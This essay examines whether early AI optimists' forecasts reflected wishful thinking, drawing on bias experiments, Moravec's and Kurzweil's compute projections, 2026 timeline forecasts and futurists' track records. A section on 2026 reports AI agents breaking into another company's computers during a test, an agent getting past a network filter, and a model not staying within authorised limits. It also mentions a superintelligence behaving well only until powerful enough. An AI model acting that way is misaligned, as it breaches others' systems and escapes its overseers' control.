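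Farmers predicted £10,118 on average and bakers £9,728. The gap of £390 is only about 3 per cent of the possible range, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Some students may even have had a reason to bias their answers the other way, since a cautious farmer could predict a low price so that the bonus would make up for a bad sale. Thirteen students admitted to biasing their predictions, and when Mayraz left them out of the main analysis in the 2011 version of *Wishful Thinking*, the gap rose to £452.

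The gap seemed to widen with uncertainty, as the model implies. It was £579 in the six charts where students felt least confident and £200 in the other six. Raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 did not reduce the gap, so the students probably weren't holding a pleasant belief that they would give up if it cost them more. Mayraz also halved the stakes for 26 students. Their gap was smaller, but the group was too small to show whether that was luck.

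*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later study by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate the result and found pessimism instead. It also reports that one other economist found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and that another found no sign of it when people updated their chances of winning a prize.

### Predictions and probabilities

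There were already doubts before Mayraz's experiment. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed 17 reports of experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they couldn't control. Many involved packs of cards. In one from 1951, children drew from packs in which one card in ten was a picture. Nearly half of the children expected to draw a picture when it would win them a point, but none expected to when it would lose them one. A similar study of adults found a much weaker effect, with 61 per cent expecting the card when it won points and 48 per cent when it lost them.

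Krizan and Windschitl pooled the results for adults and found that the odds of people predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it. That is about the difference between 40 and 60 per cent of people predicting it. But when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence, the average effect was almost zero (0.01 standard deviations), and about half the studies found an effect in the direction of pessimism. In five samples with more lifelike questions, the effect was 0.20, which psychologists usually call small.

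One explanation is that people guess the outcome they want when they have to name one and think any answer would be a guess. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues found support for this in *The desirability bias in predictions*. It could explain how an enthusiast might announce that the future will be wonderful, yet give a modest probability when asked for one. Some of Kurzweil's readers may likewise have read his "better than even" as a definite yes.

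Outside the laboratory, people often expect what they want. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters thought he would win, and 73 per cent of Hoover's supporters thought Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl warn that this doesn't show that wanting an outcome makes people expect it. The two groups may have heard different things about the candidates, and some voters prefer a candidate because he seems likely to win.

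The same problem applies to the early optimists. People who already expected technology to turn out well had the most reason to join a transhumanist mailing list. Such a list would be full of people who both wanted and expected a good future, even if their wishes had never affected their forecasts.

Card games may also understate the bias in long-range forecasts. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their optimism when they know somebody can check their prediction, and when they fear disappointment. Card players learn within seconds whether they were right, but someone who predicts the long-run future will never face a final check. Even frequent checks may not reduce optimism much. Massey (2011) suggested that experience could make people better at judging which outcomes are likely without making them less optimistic. The MindBlog summary (2011) reports that football fans were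 as optimistic after four months of feedback as after four weeks.

Krizan and Windschitl left out cases where people could influence the outcome, because a wish can then be a good reason for optimism. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder and may reasonably expect to do better. Yudkowsky intended to work for a good future, so his wish could have justified a slightly higher estimate, but only by as much as his work would raise the chance of one.

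### Wishful thinking and fear

The most convincing recent experiments involve threats. Engelmann and colleagues ran five, with 1,714 people in all. In one, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory judged whether striped patterns, each shown for about a seventh of a second, tilted left or right. They also rated their confidence and could earn money for accuracy. Before each pattern appeared, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If the pattern tilted that way, they had a one in three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, whatever they answered.

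People recognised the dangerous pattern less accurately than the safe one. Three experiments in which 1,054 other people faced losing money gave the same result. The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, which again agrees with the idea that wishes affect judgment only when people are uncertain. In some of the experiments the highest bonus for accuracy was 200 times the lowest. Higher bonuses reduced the bias only in a task where people could take their time and count coloured dots, and only among those who made more effort.

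In the fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues presented money to 600 people as either a possible loss or a possible gain. People again showed wishful thinking when they faced a loss, but they were somewhat pessimistic when they stood to gain. The earlier studies had mostly offered prizes, which may be why their results were so mixed.

If this carries over to futurists, the fear of death or extinction distorted their forecasts more than the attraction of a wonderful future did. Many transhumanists had both motives, since a cure for ageing is attractive in itself and also a way to avoid dying of old age. A person can relieve the fear of ageing by believing that a cure is coming, and the fear of extinction by never thinking about it. But nobody has shown that a shock due in eight seconds affects beliefs in the same way as a disaster due in thirty years.

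Higher stakes do not clearly produce more bias either. Larger losses made Engelmann's participants more anxious but had no reliable effect on their wishful thinking. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (2010), Vosgerau argued that people mistake their excitement for a sign that an outcome is likely, which would make both good and bad outcomes seem more probable when a lot depends on them. De Molière and Harris could not replicate this in 2016, and their combined analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no effect. So the fact that transhumanists hoped for so much is not in itself a reason to think they were hugely biased.

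In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) rechecked a newer set of experiments, in which people with opposite goals drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Three of the experiments gave the same results even when Borghi and Shankar put back participants who had failed attention checks. They couldn't fully check the others because data and code were missing. Their recheck makes errors in the original analysis less likely, but it isn't a replication because they didn't run the experiments again.

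### Forecasters' ages

Mayraz could decide at random who would gain from a high price. Nobody can randomly assign futurists a stake in their forecasts, but their ages provide a rough substitute. A 70-year-old who hopes that technology will cure ageing needs the cure within about 15 years, while a 25-year-old can wait half a century. If wishes affect forecasts, older futurists should predict earlier dates than younger ones.

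In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named a version of this idea the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that people predict the great technological breakthrough will come just before the end of their own lives. Maes had noticed that people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers expected it to happen around the time they themselves would turn 70.

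Some well-known forecasts seem to fit the idea that forecasters choose dates they might live to see. Good predicted the ultraintelligent machine for 2000, the year he would turn 84, and Moravec predicted human-level personal computers for 2030, the year he would turn 82. Of Kurzweil's two best-known predictions, one is for 2029, when he would be 81, but the other is for 2045, when he would be 97. A few famous cases are weak evidence, though, and most middle-aged people who predict something within 40 years will name a date they might live to see, whatever their reasons.

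Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law more carefully in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They took 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection the Singularity Institute had commissioned, and compared them with the forecasters' life expectancies. If the law were true, the predicted dates would cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster. They found instead that over a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to be exciting but far enough away that the forecasters wouldn't soon have to explain a mistake.

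A sample of 95 predictions could be too small to reveal a weak tendency. A bigger limitation is that the law is about when AI will arrive, while the optimists are accused of wishful thinking about whether it will be good. A forecaster could be objective about the date and still believe that AI will be kind because the alternative is too horrible.

### How Yudkowsky explained his own mistake

The best evidence that a wish affected beliefs about whether technology was good is one optimist's account of himself. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes growing up believing that the good people were the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards, and that the bad people were like those who had once opposed smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics during childbirth. If anyone remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed that they wanted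 applause or secretly hoped to regulate the technology out of existence.

Yudkowsky had some evidence for this attitude, and in 2008 he still thought it partly right. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. A reader of his essay objected that the estimate omits the useless medicines that nobody tries to sell because they would never win approval. Another reader, about his age, had also concluded that technology had greatly improved the average person's life, but saw that this did not make every technology good. The historical record was therefore a reason for the young Yudkowsky to be optimistic, but not a good reason to dismiss every warning.

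In 1997 or 1998 he joined a debate about whether nanotechnology would make attack easier than defence. Some of his fellow enthusiasts thought defence would be easy, and talked about impregnable walls of a diamond-like material. He replied that diamond can't withstand a nuclear weapon, and that people couldn't even make computer networks secure. By the end of the argument he had noticed that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. Until then he had considered only the risk to individual lives. He decided that he had been too attached to the benefits he expected, and that he "must have flinched away from the thought of human extinction".

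The danger was fairly well known. Drexler had published a chapter on it in 1986, and one reader recalls giving a nanotechnological catastrophe roughly even odds in the late 1990s. Yudkowsky's description resembles what happened in Engelmann's laboratory more than a daydream about paradise. He says he never saw the possibility of extinction until the subject came up, so he had not calculated that it was unlikely.

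His next decision matters more for the fourth test, which is whether a belief would have changed if the reason for it had failed. His reason did fail, at least in part, because he could no longer infer from history that powerful technology would be safe. But he did not re-examine the conclusions he had based on it. He had been planning to build AI as fast as possible, and he kept that plan, now so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology. In his words, "my mind found reasons to keep" the old plans.

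That looks like a failure of the test, but two things count in his favour. He also believed at the time that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral, and the debate about nanotechnology had not challenged that belief. His new reason was also a real one, and a good new reason can justify keeping a conclusion after the original reason fails. If nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone, a benevolent AI that arrived first might prevent it.

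He had just discovered that his feelings had hidden one danger of extinction from him, which gave him a strong reason to look for the same mistake in his beliefs about AI. It is suspicious that he took several more years to find it. Suppose that a person controlled by the wish would keep the plan 90 per cent of the time, and that a person following the evidence, who still had another reason for the plan, would keep it 50 per cent of the time. If the two explanations seemed equally likely before, the probability that the wish was in control rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent, which supports the charge but is far from proof.

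Yudkowsky wrote the account ten years later, as part of a series about his past errors, and admits that he doesn't really remember how he overlooked extinction. People who have changed their minds may exaggerate how blind they used to be, because it makes a better lesson. But few people invent embarrassing motives for themselves, so the core of the story is probably true. Still, it is one teenager's story and can't show why Drexler or Kurzweil believed what they did.

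### Motives and grounds

Even if every early optimist wanted a good future and that wish raised all their estimates, it would not follow that a good future was improbable. To reject a belief merely because of its origin is to commit what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The German chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence about molecules, but chemists accept the ring because experiments support it. Similarly, Moravec may have collected computer prices because he longed to transfer his mind into a machine, but the prices had still fallen.

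The origin of a belief matters more when we have to rely on someone's judgement. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. Similarly, if an optimist would have put the chance of a good future at 60 per cent whatever the evidence, we can't learn anything from that figure. Anyone could check the data behind predictions of faster computers. Predictions that the results would be good relied much more on judgement, so evidence of wishful thinking would weaken them most.

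A critic who marks down every optimist's forecast by a fixed amount to correct for wishes is guessing too. In Mayraz's model, with the numbers used in the table, a stated 60 per cent corresponds to about 36 per cent on the evidence. But that correction assumes that ψ is 1, and the experiments on stated probabilities mostly found that wishes had a small effect or none.

Pessimists can be biased in the same way. A forecaster with a ψ of −1 would put an even chance of a good future at 27 per cent. Krizan and Windschitl note that people sometimes hold their expectations down so that a bad result will hurt less. Someone who once expected to live for thousands of years and lost that hope has an unusually strong reason to avoid being disappointed again. Researchers who depend on donations to study a danger have a reason to think it is large, just as companies that sell AI have a reason to think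 it is small. Anyone who dismisses Kurzweil's forecast because he wanted to live forever would also have to dismiss forecasts by people with these motives.

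## Whether there was time to prepare, and whether time would have helped

Ruby's main defence of the old optimism is that people once seemed to have decades to prepare, an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The commenter answered that computing power was growing too steadily for anyone to expect decades, and that more time would probably have changed nothing. Either answer, if right, would seriously weaken Ruby's defence.

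### Dates from computing power

The commenter relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Almost every industry can use faster computers, so companies would keep paying for them, and the extra power would make up for slow progress in programming. Moravec and Kurzweil had both published arguments like this before 2005.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take:

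1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its computing power at 100 trillion instructions per second. He checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He calculated that Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power when playing chess, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to the game. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov was using.

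In 1998 an AI program typically had about 500 million instructions per second, so it needed 200,000 times more, or nearly 18 doublings, to match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. That would take until about 2016 at one doubling a year, the rate at the time, or until 2033 at one every two years. Moravec expected home computers to reach that level before 2030. If he had underestimated the brain a thousandfold, ten more doublings would have made up the difference, which is why such forecasts can look so secure.

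He also attributed AI's disappointing record to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers had little money and bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so their programs stayed at about a million instructions per second. Once more power was available, programs that read printed text began to learn new typefaces from examples instead of depending on hand-written rules. An attentive reader in 1998 could have taken this as a hint that computing power mattered more than most researchers thought.

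Moravec's dates had moved a good deal by then. The table follows his own account, Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| Time of estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, built with an Apollo-sized budget | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories receive | About 2000 |
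| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The commenter dismissed 50-year forecasts, but in the mid-1980s even one of the strongest believers in computing power predicted a date 35 to 45 years away. By 2005 the same method put the date only about 25 years away, so the commenter's point is much stronger against someone writing in 2005.

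Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how much computing $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The doubling time had shrunk from three years to one. He fitted a curve in which the growth rate itself grows:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and estimated that one brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His curve of projected computing power reaches that level around 2023. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited," the appendix to his 2005 book, he halved the estimate and kept the date. He also gave a figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail, a thousand times his revised estimate, but his curve reaches it only about nine years later.

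AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the further steps behind his date of 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then have as much computing power as all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s they would have a billion times as much, which Kurzweil thought was enough to transform human life. AI Impacts reasonably asks why the change should wait until then, when each year's new machines would already match all of humanity in the early 2030s.

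### The view that AI needed new ideas

Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient", since a computer also needs software. In Edge's *The Singularity* he said many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was more controversial. He expected to get the software by copying the brain's design, since brain scanners were improving exponentially. But he never worked out how long the copying would take, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

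John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's research at Stanford, thought the computers were already good enough, and joked that AI needed a couple of Newtons and three Einsteins. His *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) said that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come. One of his examples was the board game Go, which programs still played very badly despite considerable effort. In 2016 a deep learning program beat one of the world's best players.

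Many others shared McCarthy's view. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that Moore's law would not solve, and described this as the predominant view in the field. Gordon Moore thought in 2008 that a technological singularity would probably never happen, according to Stanford's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that people might have superintelligent AI in a century, but he thought even this less likely than his fellow enthusiasts did.

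In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil that the brain looks more complicated the more researchers learn about it. They called this the "complexity brake", as quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). The argument is plausible, but AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* points out that they had no measure of progress in brain science that could show it would be too slow for a singularity by 2045.

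Ruby is therefore right that before deep learning few people assumed more computing power would be enough. But this supports Ruby's argument less than it seems to, because someone who doesn't know which ideas are missing doesn't know how long they will take to find. If McCarthy was right, the wait could have been long, but nobody could safely count on that.

Suppose that in 2005 someone gave Moravec a 20 per cent chance of being right, in which case human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Otherwise it would depend on breakthroughs, with a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year. Then:

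chance by 2030 = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99²⁵) = 38 per cent

chance by 2050 = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁵) = 49 per cent

The date by which AI has an even chance of arriving is just after 2050, close to the median answer of 2050 in the Oxford conference poll of 2011. So it was defensible in 2005 to expect AI in 45 years, but anyone who did should also have given it more than a one-in-three chance of arriving within 25. Yudkowsky and colleagues sensibly concluded in 2010 that safety plans should allow for AI arriving fairly soon.

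### Forecasts in late 2026

People who now have far more evidence still disagree by more than twenty years. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. By this they mean that an AI company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance at 50 per cent by the end of 2028. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI, though METR gave a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times.

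Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also shortened his timeline for AGI. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

At the other extreme, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and skilled forecasters in spring 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares this with the investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report, which predicts AGI in 2027. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AGI must beat the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Benaich's report doesn't define AGI, so some of the 23-year gap may come from different meanings of the term.

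Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters extrapolate from tidy tests, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research. He finds that the gap between these data and the fast forecasts grew between June and October. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that experts underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that top forecasters underestimated it even more. The methods behind the fast forecasts also have problems. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers.

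The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks a plan should work whether AI comes next year or takes longer, which would have been good advice in 2005.

### Whether safety research could use the time

The commenter also replied that a world with 50 more years would reach the late 2060s in the same position as ours. Researchers can tell whether they have made an AI more capable by checking whether it does the task, but they can't test whether a superintelligence is safe before somebody builds one. Even then, it might behave well only until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to.

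Suppose AI arrives once capability research has done 100 units of work, and is safe only if safety research has done 40 units by then. If capability research does 4 units a year and safety research does 1, AI arrives after 25 years with 25 units of safety work, which is too little. If both kinds of research go at half speed, AI arrives after 50 years, still with 25 units of safety work. If only capability research goes at half speed, AI arrives after 50 years with 50 units of safety work, which is enough. Slowing down therefore helps only if capability research slows by a larger proportion than safety research.

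Ruby was imagining such a delay, in which AI progress stalled for lack of ideas while others prepared. The commenter could not picture a coherent world in which safety was the easier problem. This seems too pessimistic about governments and law, since a missing idea about intelligence would not stop anyone from negotiating a treaty. Some preparation, such as training a new generation of researchers, also takes decades. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* argues that people should work on projects that would be useful if AGI is 20 or 50 years away, as well as urgent ones.

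The commenter's point is stronger for technical work, because a lot of safety research needs capable systems to study. Researchers may learn more in one year with such systems than in ten years without them, so the decades that seemed to lie ahead in 2005 were less useful for this work than one would expect from that much time.

A long wait could even do harm. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that if hardware kept improving while the software lagged, there would already be plenty of fast computers to run the first good program. People could make many copies at once, and AI might go from weak to overwhelming before anyone could react. On this view, waiting for McCarthy's Einsteins delayed the first warning but also shortened the time people would have to respond to it.

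### Whether institutions could use it

The commenter's example of political decay was the American constitution, which was supposedly meant to be revised often by conventions but last changed in a meaningful way in 1971, when the voting age fell to 18. That date is fair, because the only amendment ratified since, in 1992, just delays changes to the pay of members of Congress, and James Madison had proposed it in 1789.

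The rest of the claim is weaker. Thomas Jefferson wanted each generation to revise its constitution, but Madison disagreed, and the founders chose a procedure that makes amendments hard to pass. No national convention has ever met to propose one. Long gaps between amendments are also normal. Americans ratified none between 1804 and 1865, then three in five years, then none until 1913, then four in seven years. The amendments of the 1860s followed a civil war, which fits the commenter's view that almost nothing but destruction reforms institutions, but those of 1913 came in peacetime. Congress can also regulate a dangerous technology by ordinary law, as it did with atomic energy in 1946.

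Ruby answered that a small group of capable people had founded the United States, so a determined group might build something better given a few decades. That is possible, but one famous success is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Cases in which people controlled a particular technology are better evidence.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, took thirteen years from the first warning. The United States banned most spray cans containing the gases in 1978, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The treaty at first asked only for production to fall by half. Governments tightened it as the evidence grew, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Several things made this easier:

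- Only a few companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, could sell substitutes.
- The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones with the cost.
- Scientists could catch cheats by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned gas and later traced many of them to eastern China, after which the emissions fell.

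The biologists who paused some DNA experiments in 1974 moved much faster and acted before any accident. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, using sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The field was small, nobody was yet making much money from it, and the pause had a clear way to end.

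These cases show that people can use time well, and the ozone treaty needed more than a decade. AI has few of the same advantages. A company that stops developing it can lose its market to a rival, and no safe substitute offers the same profits. The commenter also thought inspectors could not easily detect AI research or chip production, which is only partly true. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide, but a finished program is easy to copy. Early optimists could have known most of this. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that AI's benefits and the advantage of having it first would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

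### The pauses and the accord of 2026

AI companies did sometimes halt work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until late August, as it described in "Path to Astra" in September. Also in September, an agent in training got past a network filter, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause other work in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

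Company leaders also began to ask for a slower pace. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it.

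An optimist can say that companies gave up time and money when they saw danger, and that real incidents supplied some of the feedback the commenter thought safety research lacked. A pessimist can say that the companies acted only after their systems had escaped control, and decided for themselves when to resume. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that by late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. OpenAI had also proposed that companies publish how well their models predict text, so that others could monitor the pace of progress.

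We might see short voluntary pauses whether or not people can control AI, so they are weak evidence that people can. Suppose the chance of seeing them was 80 per cent if people can control AI and 60 per cent if they can't. Someone who began by thinking it 50 per cent likely that people can should then move only to 57 per cent. A company that stayed paused while a rival overtook it, or a law that let inspectors halt a training run, would be much stronger evidence.

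Paul Christiano, who in 2013 expected people to handle the transition to machine intelligence, now wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz reports his warning that on the current path AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Nobody in 2005 could have taken into account Christiano's change of view, the pauses or the accord. Ruby's claim was about what people would have done with decades to prepare, so the events of 2026, which show how people behave in a hurry, don't test it.

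### How much the time had to be worth

Ruby's own numbers show how much the argument needs. Ruby now gives a good future 3 to 5 per cent, largely because so little time seems to be left, so suppose the chance is 4 per cent if AI comes quickly. In the example above, someone in 2005 could give a 62 per cent probability to having more than 25 years. To think a good future more likely than not, that person needed a chance of success, c, such that:

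0.62 × c + 0.38 × 0.04 > 0.5

This requires c to be above 78 per cent. Perhaps a quick arrival looked less hopeless in 2005, before anyone had watched companies race. But even if a quick arrival had a 20 per cent chance of going well, c would still have to be above 68 per cent.

Ruby made a weaker claim, that doom would seem less probable with 50 more years, and said the extra time might not make a difference. The ozone treaty and the biologists' pause make that claim reasonable. Putting the chance of success above two thirds would have required some evidence that people could make a superintelligence safe given enough time, and in 2005 hardly anyone had tried.

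## How old forecasts turned out, and how the question can be tested

Someone in 2005 with no direct evidence about superintelligence could have believed Kurzweil or Moravec on the grounds that futurists had been right before. Several people have checked how often futurists were right. Only one of their studies, from 2002, was available in 2005, so the others can't count for or against what an optimist believed then. But they can show whether trusting futurists was a good idea, and how hard it is to mark an old prediction right or wrong.

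### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-highest on the scale, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

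The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication, business computers everywhere and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation lasting months and mining with nuclear explosives.

It is hard to say whether 45 per cent is good because, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each innovation was. But he could estimate how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought each of the 100 on the first list was more likely than that. They also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely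 overconfident, though he notes that the book also denies trying to predict the future. A careful reader of Albright in 2005 would have treated a futurist's "very likely" as closer to an even chance.

### Three science fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky wanted to test people who were not famous for having been right. He remembered hearing of the "Big Three" of science fiction and looked up their names, which were Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, which collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction about technology as right, wrong or ambiguous. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for a prescient idea with no trend behind it.

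Karnofsky used only predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Most had no date, so Arb usually filled in the average for that author. His percentages leave out the ambiguous cases, which include near misses. The last column of the table shows the percentages if those cases all count as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without ambiguous cases | Share right, if ambiguous cases are wrong |
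|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov made the most impressive correct predictions. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and some of his easier correct predictions were that nobody would do something impossible, such as travel through time.

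Arb offered to pay readers who found mistakes, and some comments under Karnofsky's essay show how much the scores depend on interpretation. Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar network. Arb marked this right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. After a reader objected, Arb changed the mark to ambiguous, but the reader thought it should be marked wrong.

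The same reader questioned the scoring of Heinlein's 1949 prediction that interplanetary travel was people's "when you pay for it". Arb took this to mean commercial trips and marked it wrong. The reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready if somebody funded it, and on that reading the prediction may well be true. Many early optimists made conditional predictions of this kind. Good, for example, made his on the condition that the ultraintelligent machine be docile. If such a machine killed everyone, that could mean either that he was wrong or that his condition had not been met.

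Another reader doubted that Karnofsky had avoided selecting writers for successful predictions, because a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous might never have joined the Big Three. The worry is reasonable for fiction, but Arb scored their non-fiction predictions, and Heinlein kept his reputation even though his did poorly.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's forecasts matter more here because he was one of the early optimists. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in some detail. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the part about 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them. The volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false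 or weakly false. Kurzweil has claimed that 127 of 147 predictions, or 86 per cent, were correct.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers were to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they chose "true" 12 per cent of the time, "weakly true" 12, "cannot decide" 10, "weakly false" 15 and "false" 52.

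Some of the failed predictions may only be late. A reader of Armstrong's first assessment noted in 2020 that speech recognition and translation had recently become about as good as Kurzweil had predicted for 2019, but that his predictions about hardware and biology had done worse. Most of the 2019 predictions should be true by 2029 if he was ten years early, or by 2039 if progress takes twice as long as he expected. Someone could test this by asking new volunteers to judge the same 105 statements in those years.

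### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky calls the record of the three science fiction writers "fine" and Kurzweil's somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed a different set of futurists in 2022 and thought they had done badly. He started with the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia and scored those whose predictions were precise enough to check. Patrick Dixon, who advises companies on trends, got 10 per cent right, Kurzweil 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Luu also looked at some people outside the list whom he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half right, mostly on questions five to ten years ahead.

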